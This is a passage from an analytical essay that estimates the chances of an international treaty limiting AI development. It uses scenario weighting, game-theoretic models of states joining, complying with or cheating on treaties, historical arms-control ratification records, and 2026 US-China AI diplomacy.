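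Estimators can instead name a few scenarios, estimate every link within each one, and weight the results. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a two-day workshop like this with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Around 20 experts and forecasters worked with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI progressed and whether labs and countries cooperated. In one story for the scenario where a pause lasts, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries. The US then pushes for a treaty banning training runs above about 10^28 arithmetic operations, and China joins to keep its access to chips.

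Scenarios show the common cause, but they need more judgements. Three scenarios with four links each require 12 probabilities and two weights. On average, only five or six people answered each of the workshop's questions, and Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". Scenarios can also go out of date. In the workshop's pause scenario, China is at least five years behind, which doesn't fit McGuire's description of 2026.

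Links can still rise and fall together within a scenario. Suppose the alarmed world is equally likely to be friendly, with adoption at 0.9 and compliance at 0.95, or hostile, with adoption at 0.3 and compliance at 0.65. Average adoption and compliance are still 0.6 and 0.8, but the overall estimate rises from 9.1% to 9.9%. That is small compared with the earlier rise from 4.45% to 9.1%, so a few well-chosen scenarios may be enough.

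A simulation can include the common cause as a variable. In each run, the computer draws a level of alarm, calculates every link from it and multiplies the links together. The estimate is the average over thousands of runs. Gan's model does something similar with compute growth and monitoring costs, which affect both joining and cheating. The drawback is that the modeller has to decide how the shared variable behaves, usually without data.

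That decision can matter as much as the links themselves. Suppose alarm runs from 0 to 1, and each link moves in a straight line from its indifferent value to its alarmed one. If alarm follows a beta distribution (a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1) with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.14, every link has the same average as before. But the answer is 4.8%, hardly more than the 4.45% from multiplying averages. The links are perfectly correlated in both this version and the one with two worlds, but they vary much less here because alarm is usually moderate. An estimator therefore has to judge how often extreme alarm occurs, as well as how closely the links follow it.

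Some simulations skip the shared variable and set the correlations directly. Clemen and Reilly (1999) describe how to do this with a copula, a function that combines separately estimated distributions into a joint distribution, and test how much the assessed correlations change the result. This approach needs fewer judgements, but *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) argues that ordinary correlation is a natural measure only for the normal distribution and related distributions.

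An estimator who can't defend any assumption about dependence can calculate bounds instead, a method that Tucker, Ginzburg and Oberkampf review. In the alarm example, if only the three averages are known, the product could be anywhere from 0 to 21.5%.

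## Game theory: why states join, comply or cheat

The steps by which a treaty would reduce risk, such as adoption and compliance, are correlated partly because the same governments decide several of them. China would weigh much the same gains and losses when deciding whether to sign an AI treaty as when later deciding whether to cheat on it. Game theory studies choices like these, where the best option for each side depends on what the others do.

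### When cheating pays

A state that acts on expected costs and benefits will cheat if

**G > d × L**

where G is what it gains by cheating, L is what it loses if caught, and d is again the detection probability. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 20, detection has to be more likely than not to keep the state honest. At d = 0.4 the expected loss is only 8, so cheating pays. At d = 0.6 it is 12, and cheating doesn't pay.

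The loss depends on whether other governments act on the violations they detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to respond seriously to violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If other states punished only 60% of the violations they detected, the expected loss after detection would fall from 20 to 12, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 83% to deter cheating. If they punished fewer than half, even certain detection would not be enough.

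A decisive lead in AI could make the gain from cheating much larger. Aarne and Petrie suggest judging an agreement by how much the first state to defect would raise its chance of winning the race. Suppose winning is worth 200. A secret project that raises the chance of winning by five percentage points is then worth 10, but one that raises it by 30 is worth 60, and a loss of 20 can't deter it even if detection is certain. Ordinary sanctions may therefore be too small, and the other side would have to take away the lead by catching up or stopping the project before it finishes.

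Gan assumes that a timely response does take the lead away. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, while a country that secretly advances without being caught gets 3.2. Successful cheating therefore yields 0.7 more than complying, and getting caught lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, so a detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or 32%, is enough to deter cheating. Doubling the value of strategic control in Gan's formulas raises this threshold to 50%, and it stays below 70% however valuable control becomes. But deterrence at 32% assumes that governments calculate correctly, and one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

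### What a good compliance record means

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubt that states often calculate whether to comply or cheat. Reconsidering a treaty takes time and staff, so governments tend to follow the rule they already have, and an official who proposes to break it has to persuade everyone else. States also negotiate the text themselves, so it is likely to suit their interests. When they fall short, the usual reasons are unclear rules, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and social or economic changes that nobody could control.

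Chayes and Chayes treat states' tendency to comply as an assumption that helps people design better treaties, not as something they have measured. They say that nobody could verify the general level of compliance, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that compliance looks good because most treaties ask for little. They compare states to a school orchestra that rehearses less after a budget cut but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. They judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

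Their model of a tariff agreement shows why deeper treaties are harder to enforce. Both countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish the other's cheating by raising tariffs again. The punishment has to last two periods to support a 5% cut. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

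The historical evidence in the paper mostly fits its argument. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles froze the number of land-based launchers at roughly what the two sides already had or were building. The second would have let nuclear weapons increase by 50–70%. Most cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. Trade and European integration became much deeper, and enforcement became stronger at the same time. The START agreement fits less well, since it cut warheads by 40% without provisions for enforcement. Downs and his co-authors answer that the Soviet political system had changed by then, so the comparison with earlier Soviet behaviour may exaggerate the treaty's depth.

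Some treaty violations are hard to blame on unclear rules. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% bigger than Japan announced. US officials missed most of Japan's violations and, for domestic political reasons, did little about the ones they knew of.

The dispute greatly affects the compliance estimate. If Chayes and Chayes are right, an estimator can start from a high probability and ask whether the text defines a "training run" clearly and whether each government can control its own companies. If Downs and colleagues are right, the record of past treaties is weak evidence about a demanding one. Suppose 90 shallow treaties have 95% compliance and ten deep ones have 50%. The average is 90.5%, nearly double the right figure for another deep treaty. MIRI's proposed halt would be very deep, and a state could gain enormously by breaking it, so the argument of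 Downs and colleagues seems the better guide. Chayes and Chayes may be right about a treaty that only requires companies to submit their models for testing.

### Who joins, and on what terms

The economist Scott Barrett, whose 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* is about environmental treaties, treats participation, compliance and depth (how much a treaty requires of its members) as a single problem. Strict terms and heavy penalties both discourage states from joining. Heavy penalties also make cheating less attractive to members, but a violator can withdraw if the penalty is worse than leaving. Penalties therefore won't achieve much unless membership is worth more to states than staying outside.

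An example with ten identical states shows how a state can gain more by staying outside an agreement. Each state that restrains itself loses 3.5 but provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. No state would restrain itself alone, but if all ten did, each would gain 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. A group of four gains 0.5 per member. If one leaves, the other three would lose by continuing, so the agreement collapses and the leaver loses its 0.5. A group of five gains 1.5 per member, but a member that leaves gets 4, because the remaining four carry on. The agreement therefore holds with four members, and the other six benefit without restraining themselves.

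Now suppose each state gives up 9.5 by exercising restraint. Restraint is then worthwhile only if all ten states join, and all ten will, but each gains only 0.5. This illustrates Barrett's main result on the subject, that large coalitions hold when cooperation brings small gains, but most states prefer to stay outside when the gains are large. Rewards for members can keep them in. In the first version, a member that leaves a group of five or more avoids a loss of 3.5 but forgoes a benefit of 1, so any members-only benefit above 2.5 would keep all ten inside. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members worked this way, and access to AI chips could do the same for an AI treaty.

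The US and China differ from the ten states because if either left the treaty, the other would probably stop restraining itself. Neither can therefore expect to benefit from the other's restraint without restraining itself, except by cheating in secret. This makes joining less of a free-rider problem for them than for smaller AI powers.

Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found that a treaty can attract more members if it sets pollution cuts but leaves investment in green technology to each country. In their model, most countries stay outside a treaty that sets both. When countries choose their own investment, members invest too little because they worry that their new technology will lead others to demand deeper cuts from them in the next negotiation. A long agreement solves this problem, but only a large coalition will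 commit to one. If a country left, the remaining members would sign only a short agreement, and this threat can keep it in.

The result probably doesn't apply to AI, because more AI chips make a pause easier to break, as in Gan's model, whereas green technology makes a pollution limit easier to keep.

### Inspections that reveal too much

So far we have assumed that negotiators can raise the probability of detection by paying for more inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the information inspectors collect. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. In the first example, the probability of detection has to exceed 50%. If inspections become dangerous to the host once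 they can detect 60% of violations, a deal is possible with detection between 50% and 60%, but if they become dangerous at 40%, no deal is possible.

Without this trade-off, the two sides in their model can always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. Perfect monitoring would reveal cheating as soon as it began, so the cheater would get no head start.

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. The US was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not aircraft or armies. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspections, which Britain refused because they would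 have shown how low its stocks of war material were. In the 1980s the US dropped its demand to inspect Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere". The two sides then agreed on inspections that included a sensor at one factory, which could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Their paper also explains what makes the trade-off mild or severe, and that explanation can be applied to AI data centres. The paper compares plants that make fissile material, which are few, large and slow, with the work of turning that material into weapons, which is small-scale, quick and easy to hide on a military base. The largest AI training runs look more like the plants. They need very large buildings, many of which are owned by private companies. Inspectors who only counted chips would learn little about anything else.

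Checking what the chips are doing is harder. The same chips can train a new model or serve customers, and states don't want to lose the civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes this problem for military technology generally. An inspector who examined the code for a training run could learn how a rival trains its models. In Gan's calibration, a follower six months behind gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, so the US would have much more to lose from leaks than China. China would have its own reason to refuse inspections, because foreign inspectors learn more from a country that publishes less about itself.

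The trade-off would probably be worst for the parts of the MIRI draft that go beyond large data centres. Its ban on research covers work that small teams can do almost anywhere, and its limit of 16 H100 chips would bring many small sites under inspection. A treaty like CHARTS, which covers the largest training runs, would face a milder trade-off.

Technology might ease the problem, as the missile sensor did. Aarne and Petrie propose chips that prove how their owners use them, which could confirm that a run was permitted without exposing the code. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states deploy AI agents designed to refuse orders that would break a treaty, which could reduce the need to monitor each government's instructions to its agents. Other parties would still have to check that a government was using those agents and not unrestricted ones. An independent inspectorate could limit its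 reports to whether each state complied, but both sides would have to believe that the other's spies hadn't infiltrated it. That may be hard, since US intelligence used UN weapons inspections to spy on Iraq.

Politics also affects how much inspection states accept. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to sign agreements with light monitoring, while those that had expected the other side to deceive them risk agreeing to intensive inspections.

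### Models of an AI race

Much recent work is about whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that it is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers a mutual pause to winning a dangerous race and would race only if it feared the other was racing.

A treaty needs less verification if states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers a mutual pause to racing alone. Suppose a state gets 4 if both pause, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it pauses alone. It should pause if it thinks the other state is more than 50% likely to pause. If a mutual race is worth only 0.2, because it would probably end in disaster, that threshold falls to about 17%. In Gan's game, racing alone is worth more than a mutual pause, so trust can't replace monitoring.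 The two models differ on whether a government would want a lead in superintelligence even if it might be unable to control the technology.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for both possibilities. Two states choose once, at the same time, whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. The result depends on C, the cost of a catastrophe divided by the value of winning safely. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and chance has little influence on who wins, their formulas give these ranges:

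| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Stable outcomes |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause, or both race |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause |

If the outcome of the race depends more on chance, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then adds less to the chance of winning. If the loser still gets 30% of the prize, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9. The paper argues that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how much advantage a government would give up.

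The two models differ on how a gap between the rivals affects a pause. By Roussel's formulas, equal rivals join a mutual pause only if C is above 1.6. If one state would win 73% of the time when both made the same choice, the weaker one joins only if C is above about 2.8. A pause is therefore easiest between equals in Roussel's model, whereas in Gan's model equals have the least time to respond to cheating. Roussel's game has no monitoring or retaliation, so response time can't matter. Gan's result is more relevant to a treaty with inspections, but it depends heavily on how quickly a follower could catch up.

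Neither model can supply a probability for the chain. Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control in the game, and Roussel and colleagues chose their own ranges. Both models leave out third countries and treat each country as one decision-maker, although a US president facing an election may value a pause differently from their successor. Where a mutual pause is stable, mutual racing can be stable too. In Gan's game, this is true even after both countries have accepted the agreement, so meeting the condition for cooperation doesn't mean compliance is likely.

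Gan's conclusion also depends on what counts as winning. If the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and the leader waits the full term, the follower overtakes it, but the leader is still first to build AI that outperforms the best human experts, in month 39.6. The follower gains from cheating only if it can use its temporary lead before then. An estimator who doubts that the follower could do this should estimate higher compliance than the model suggests.

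## Treaty records: how often security agreements are signed, ratified and enter into force

Game-theoretic models can't estimate how likely governments are to adopt an AI agreement. The history of arms control is more useful for estimating the chance that a signed treaty enters into force. It helps much less with the chance that governments sign one, because nobody keeps a complete list of treaties that governments proposed but never signed.

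### Twenty agreements since 1945

The table lists 20 major security agreements and leaves out regional ones. A "great-power limit" is a treaty that restricted the nuclear weapons, missile defences or nuclear tests of the US and the Soviet Union (later Russia). For treaties open to many states, the first date is when the treaty opened for signature.

| Agreement | Signed | In force | Years between | Great-power limit |
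| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antarctic Treaty | Dec 1959 | Jun 1961 | 1.6 | |
| Partial Test Ban | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 0.2 | yes |
| Outer Space Treaty | Jan 1967 | Oct 1967 | 0.7 | |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 | 1.7 | |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | 3.0 | |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | 0.4 | yes |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | 0.4 | yes |
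| Threshold Test Ban | Jul 1974 | Dec 1990 | 16.4 | yes |
| SALT II | Jun 1979 | never | – | yes |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Dec 1987 | Jun 1988 | 0.5 | yes |
| START I | Jul 1991 | Dec 1994 | 3.3 | yes |
| START II | Jan 1993 | never | – | yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | 4.3 | |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | Sep 1996 | not yet | – | yes |
| Landmine ban | Dec 1997 | Mar 1999 | 1.2 | |
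| Moscow Treaty | May 2002 | Jun 2003 | 1.0 | yes |
| Cluster munitions ban | Dec 2008 | Aug 2010 | 1.7 | |
| New START | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | 0.8 | yes |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Jun 2013 | Dec 2014 | 1.6 | |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Sep 2017 | Jan 2021 | 3.3 | |

Seventeen of the 20 agreements (85%) entered into force, with a median delay of 1.6 years. Including the two main European treaties of the early 1990s, on conventional forces and on observation flights, brings the count to 19 of 22 and leaves the median unchanged.

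Eight of the 11 great-power limits entered into force, or 73%. All three failures are in this group, but with so few treaties that could be chance. If three failures were spread at random across the 20 agreements, all three would be great-power limits about 14% of the time.

The median delay for great-power limits is only about eight months, but this is misleading because it leaves out the treaties that never took effect. Six of the 11 took effect within about a year, two took more than two years, and three never took effect. If those three count as endless delays, the median rises to a year. The share in force within two years of signature may be a more useful figure for an AI agreement that has to work quickly. It is 60% for the whole table and 55% for great-power limits.

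A treaty can also enter into force without the states that matter most. The 2017 ban on nuclear weapons took effect in January 2021, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. The US, Russia and China are all outside the landmine and cluster munitions bans. Of the 11 treaties in the table that were open to many states, the US and China have both joined five: the Antarctic, Outer Space and Non-Proliferation treaties and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. China is not among the 126 parties to the 1963 test ban listed in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023).

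Most of those five required little of either country. Neither had military bases in Antarctica or nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets both keep their nuclear weapons. The chemical weapons treaty required more, since the US had to destroy a large stockpile under international inspection. But in 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature, Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of that stockpile.

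The great-power limits have a similar bias. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear forces much. President George W. Bush intended to make the cuts in the Moscow Treaty anyway and put them in a treaty only because Russia insisted. The clearest exception is the INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles and took effect six months after signing. So a demanding treaty can enter into force quickly, but the 73% comes mostly from undemanding ones and is probably too high for a treaty halting AI development.

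### Why signed treaties stall

Several of the stalled treaties ran into a crisis between signature and ratification. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after it signed SALT II, and President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, which never took place. START I took more than three years to enter into force because the Soviet Union broke up, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet weapons on their territory, had to join first.

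Both the US and Russia approved START II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation Activities*, but the treaty still failed. The US Senate approved it in 1996. The Russian parliament did so in 2000, on the condition that the US accept further agreements on missile defence, which the Senate never approved. In June 2002 the US left the ABM Treaty, and the next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

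The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, was not ratified until 16 years after it was signed, mainly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. The two governments agreed on better measurements in 1990, and the Senate then approved the treaty unanimously. Verification research might therefore make ratification of an AI treaty more likely too.

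An unratified treaty can still have some effect, as assumed in the tree. The US and the Soviet Union both said in 1976 that they would respect the 150-kiloton cap, and they broadly kept to SALT II's limits until Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, has the worst ratification record of the major treaties. It cannot take effect until all 44 states with nuclear reactors named in its text have ratified it. President Clinton signed it in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. The Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against; approval required 67 in favour. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification but never asked the Senate to vote again.

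The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacks ratifications from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it enters into force. The US, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the US. Almost 180 other states have ratified. The treaty is still not in force after 30 years, although nearly all states have stopped testing.

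The entry condition explains much of this. If each of the 44 states were 95% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that all of them did would be only about 10%, compared with 90% for an agreement that needs just two states. Negotiators wanted every state that might build a bomb to be bound from the start, which meant that any one of them could keep the treaty out of force. An AI treaty that required ratification by every country with a large data centre would have the same problem. One that needed only the US and China would avoid it, but more of the risk would then come from states outside the treaty.

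A treaty can also stall because governments wait for each other to ratify. Many analysts expect China to ratify the test ban only after the US does. A 1925 convention on the arms trade needed 14 ratifications and received 16, but according to SIPRI it never entered into force because many of the states had made their ratification conditional on ratification by others. The US and China could avoid this by exchanging their ratifications on the same day, as the US and Russia did with New START.

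### How long treaties last

Link f in the chain formula also requires the treaty to stay in force, and great-power limits have not lasted well. Of the nine treaties that the US signed with the Soviet Union or Russia, six (67%) bound both sides five years after signature. Only four (44%) did after ten years: the ABM and INF treaties, START I and New START. The count rises to five if it includes the Moscow Treaty, which New START replaced.

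The US withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. Russia had stopped taking part in New START's inspections by 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. SIPRI (2026) considers the future size of the US and Russian arsenals uncertain as a result. Only the Threshold Test Ban remains in force.

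An executive agreement would skip the Senate vote, but a later president could leave it just as easily. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the Obama administration didn't submit as a treaty, took effect within months, and President Trump abandoned it in 2018. Anyone who raises the probability of entry into force because no Senate vote is needed should also lower the probability that the agreement lasts.

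### Proposals that nobody signed

The 73% and 85% figures apply only to signed treaties. Using them as the chance that a proposed treaty will take effect would be a serious mistake, because lists of treaties mostly leave out proposals that were never signed.

The Baruch Plan is probably the most relevant of these. In June 1946 the US proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activity, with inspections and no veto to protect violators. The US would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A UN commission endorsed the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, never adopted it. MIRI's draft resembles the Baruch Plan more than it resembles New START, but the plan isn't in the table because nobody signed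 it.

A treaty to stop the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, has been on the agenda since 1993. The UN's Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, has never got negotiations properly under way, and Pakistan has blocked them since 2009. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, includes this treaty on its list, which is unusual in covering treaties that were proposed but never negotiated.

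Other proposals got further before they failed. Negotiators worked for more than six years on inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the US rejected the draft in 2001. In 2020 the Trump administration tried and failed to agree a short extension of New START with Russia. It also wanted a treaty covering all American, Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons, but China refused to join the talks.

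The number of such failures depends on what counts as a proposal. If one serious proposal failed for every great-power limit that governments signed, 50% of proposals would have been signed and about 36% would have entered into force. With three failures for every signed limit, the rates would be 25% and 18%. Counting every think-tank draft or suggestion in a speech would push both rates close to zero. While working on the CHARTS proposal, Guest looked hard for data on how often countries conclude the agreements they propose, and was more than 90% confident that no good dataset exists.

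Failed proposals can lead to later successes. In 1954, India's prime minister called for an end to nuclear tests. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union began formal negotiations in 1958, failed to agree on inspections, and in 1963 settled for a ban that left out underground tests. Counting each proposal separately gives several failures, but counting all proposals on the same subject together gives one success after nine years. Estimating the chance that any AI treaty is signed by 2036 requires counting by subject, which gives a higher success rate.

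### How long negotiations take

Guest used five groups of past agreements to estimate how long an AI agreement like CHARTS would take to negotiate:

| Group of agreements | What the time covers | Mean (years) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms control | start of formal talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% |
| First agreements to cover a category of nuclear weapons | start of formal talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% |
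| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the inspection agreement taking effect | 9.4 | 20% |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | first written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | first written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% |

The weighted average is 4.5 years, of which the inspection agreements contribute 1.9. Their figure includes the time to take effect, while the others count only the time to signature. Without the inspection agreements, the average is 3.3 years. They may still be relevant, since an AI agreement would need inspections that nobody has fully designed, but it would be clearer to add their time separately.

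Guest's final estimate was four years from when policymakers and the public start taking the danger seriously, with a 90% range of two to eight. He expected fear to make governments move faster than in the past cases. The best example is the 1963 test ban, which the three governments signed less than ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The final round of talks took under two weeks, but the governments had already been discussing a test ban for five years. New START also took only about a year to negotiate, largely because the negotiators could adapt the inspection rules of START I. AI has no earlier rules to adapt, so the first-agreement figure of 3.9 years seems the better guide.

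All five averages probably understate how long negotiations take, because they include only those that succeeded. They include START I, which took nine years, but not the fissile material treaty, which has taken more than 30 years so far.

Guest estimated a 70% chance that an agreement would take full effect, or that states would informally follow most of it, within six months of signature. Only four of the 11 great-power limits formally entered into force that quickly. His figure may not be too high, because it also counts informal compliance and assumes that governments are frightened, but the record does not support a higher one.

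### The one binding AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, has produced the only binding international treaty on AI so far. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and commits states to make their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, but not China (Council of Europe, 2026).

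The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe announced, but doesn't count towards the three because it is not a member. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's page on the convention still showed no other ratification. Even if the other four ratifications came in December 2026, the treaty's waiting period would delay its entry into force until April 2027, about 2.6 years after it opened for signature.

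That is slower than the median in the table but normal for this organisation. Its cybercrime convention, which had the same condition for entry into force, also took 2.6 years, and its 1981 data protection convention took 4.7 years.

The treaty also requires much less than a limit on training would. It exempts activities that protect national security and lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies directly, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". The EU plans to comply through its existing AI Act. So the slow progress can't be due to the burden of complying. Such a treaty isn't urgent for most governments, and one that governments signed because they feared a catastrophe could move much faster. The US signature may still be a useful warning, because the Biden administration signed on the first day and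 Trump, who returned to office four months later, has not sought ratification.

### Where the US and China stand

The US and China have never signed a bilateral treaty limiting their weapons. China has about 620 nuclear warheads by SIPRI's estimate, many fewer than the US or Russia, and is adding to them faster than any other country. Chinese officials have long said that those two countries should cut their arsenals first. If China sees itself as behind in AI too, it may object to a freeze for the same reason.

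The AI agreements that the US and China made in 2026 don't limit AI development. When the two governments announced their AI dialogue and incident channel in September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report incidents to them. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

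Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never carry out major military actions without human involvement. VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Biden and Xi reached a similar but narrower understanding in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and no treaty followed.

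The US government opposes international regulation of AI, though not consistently. Trump has said that the US rejects "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But after his summit with Xi, he said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided these didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, Epoch Times, 2026). He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, "super intelligence". In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

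The incident channel might lead to a larger agreement, but it is better evidence that the US and China take accidents seriously than that they are ready to accept limits. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban seven weeks later, but the Cuban missile crisis probably caused both. The US and China have had hotlines since 1998, and no arms limits have followed. When the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

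The great powers have been similarly reluctant in negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. On 21 November the 128 parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to work towards measures by 2028. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so the final text left open whether the measures would be binding.

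Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Supporters of a landmine ban did that in 1996, after members of the same convention agreed only to modest restrictions, and they opened a treaty for signature the next year. It took effect 15 months later without the US, Russia or China. In 2025 and 2026 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left it because they feared a Russian attack. That route works for weapons that a coalition can stigmatise, but it wouldn't work for an AI limit that needs the US and China to join.

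### What the records imply for adoption

The record supports an estimate of about 0.67 for entry into force if the treaty has to last five years and about 0.5 if it has to last ten, so the 0.7 in the earlier example is a little optimistic.

There is no equally good base rate for signature, but the negotiating times limit what is plausible. Suppose serious negotiations on AI limits are equally likely to start at any point in a ten-year period. If they take four years, only those that start in the first six years can end in time, so 60% could produce a signed treaty within the period. The share is 80% if they take two years and 20% if they take eight.

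If talks take four years, the 0.3 for signature in the earlier example requires, say, a 70% chance that serious negotiations start within the decade and a 70% chance that they succeed given enough time (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.29). Those chances look too high given that, at the end of 2026, the two governments were discussing incident reports and neither had proposed a limit on the other's AI development. With 40% and 50% instead, the probability of signature is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12%. Multiplying by 0.67 gives about an 8% probability of adoption, compared with 21% in the example.

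The 40% and 50% figures are judgements, and a frightening accident could raise both at once. It could also shorten negotiations, especially if a workable text and an inspection method already existed. If talks took two years instead of four and both figures were 70%, the chance of signature would be 39%.

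## Statistical studies: whether treaties change what states do

A treaty lowers risk only if it makes states do something they would not have done otherwise, so a strong record of compliance with past treaties doesn't by itself justify raising the invented example's compliance figure above 0.6. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. Only North Korea has withdrawn. Most members, however, never wanted nuclear weapons. Costa Rica, which has no army, complies every year, but the treaty doesn't make it any less dangerous.

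### Compliance and causal effect

Let q be the probability that states would keep to the limits without a treaty, perhaps because they were frightened or had better uses for their chips. As before, c is the probability that they comply with the treaty once it is in force. The treaty therefore raises the probability of restraint by c − q.

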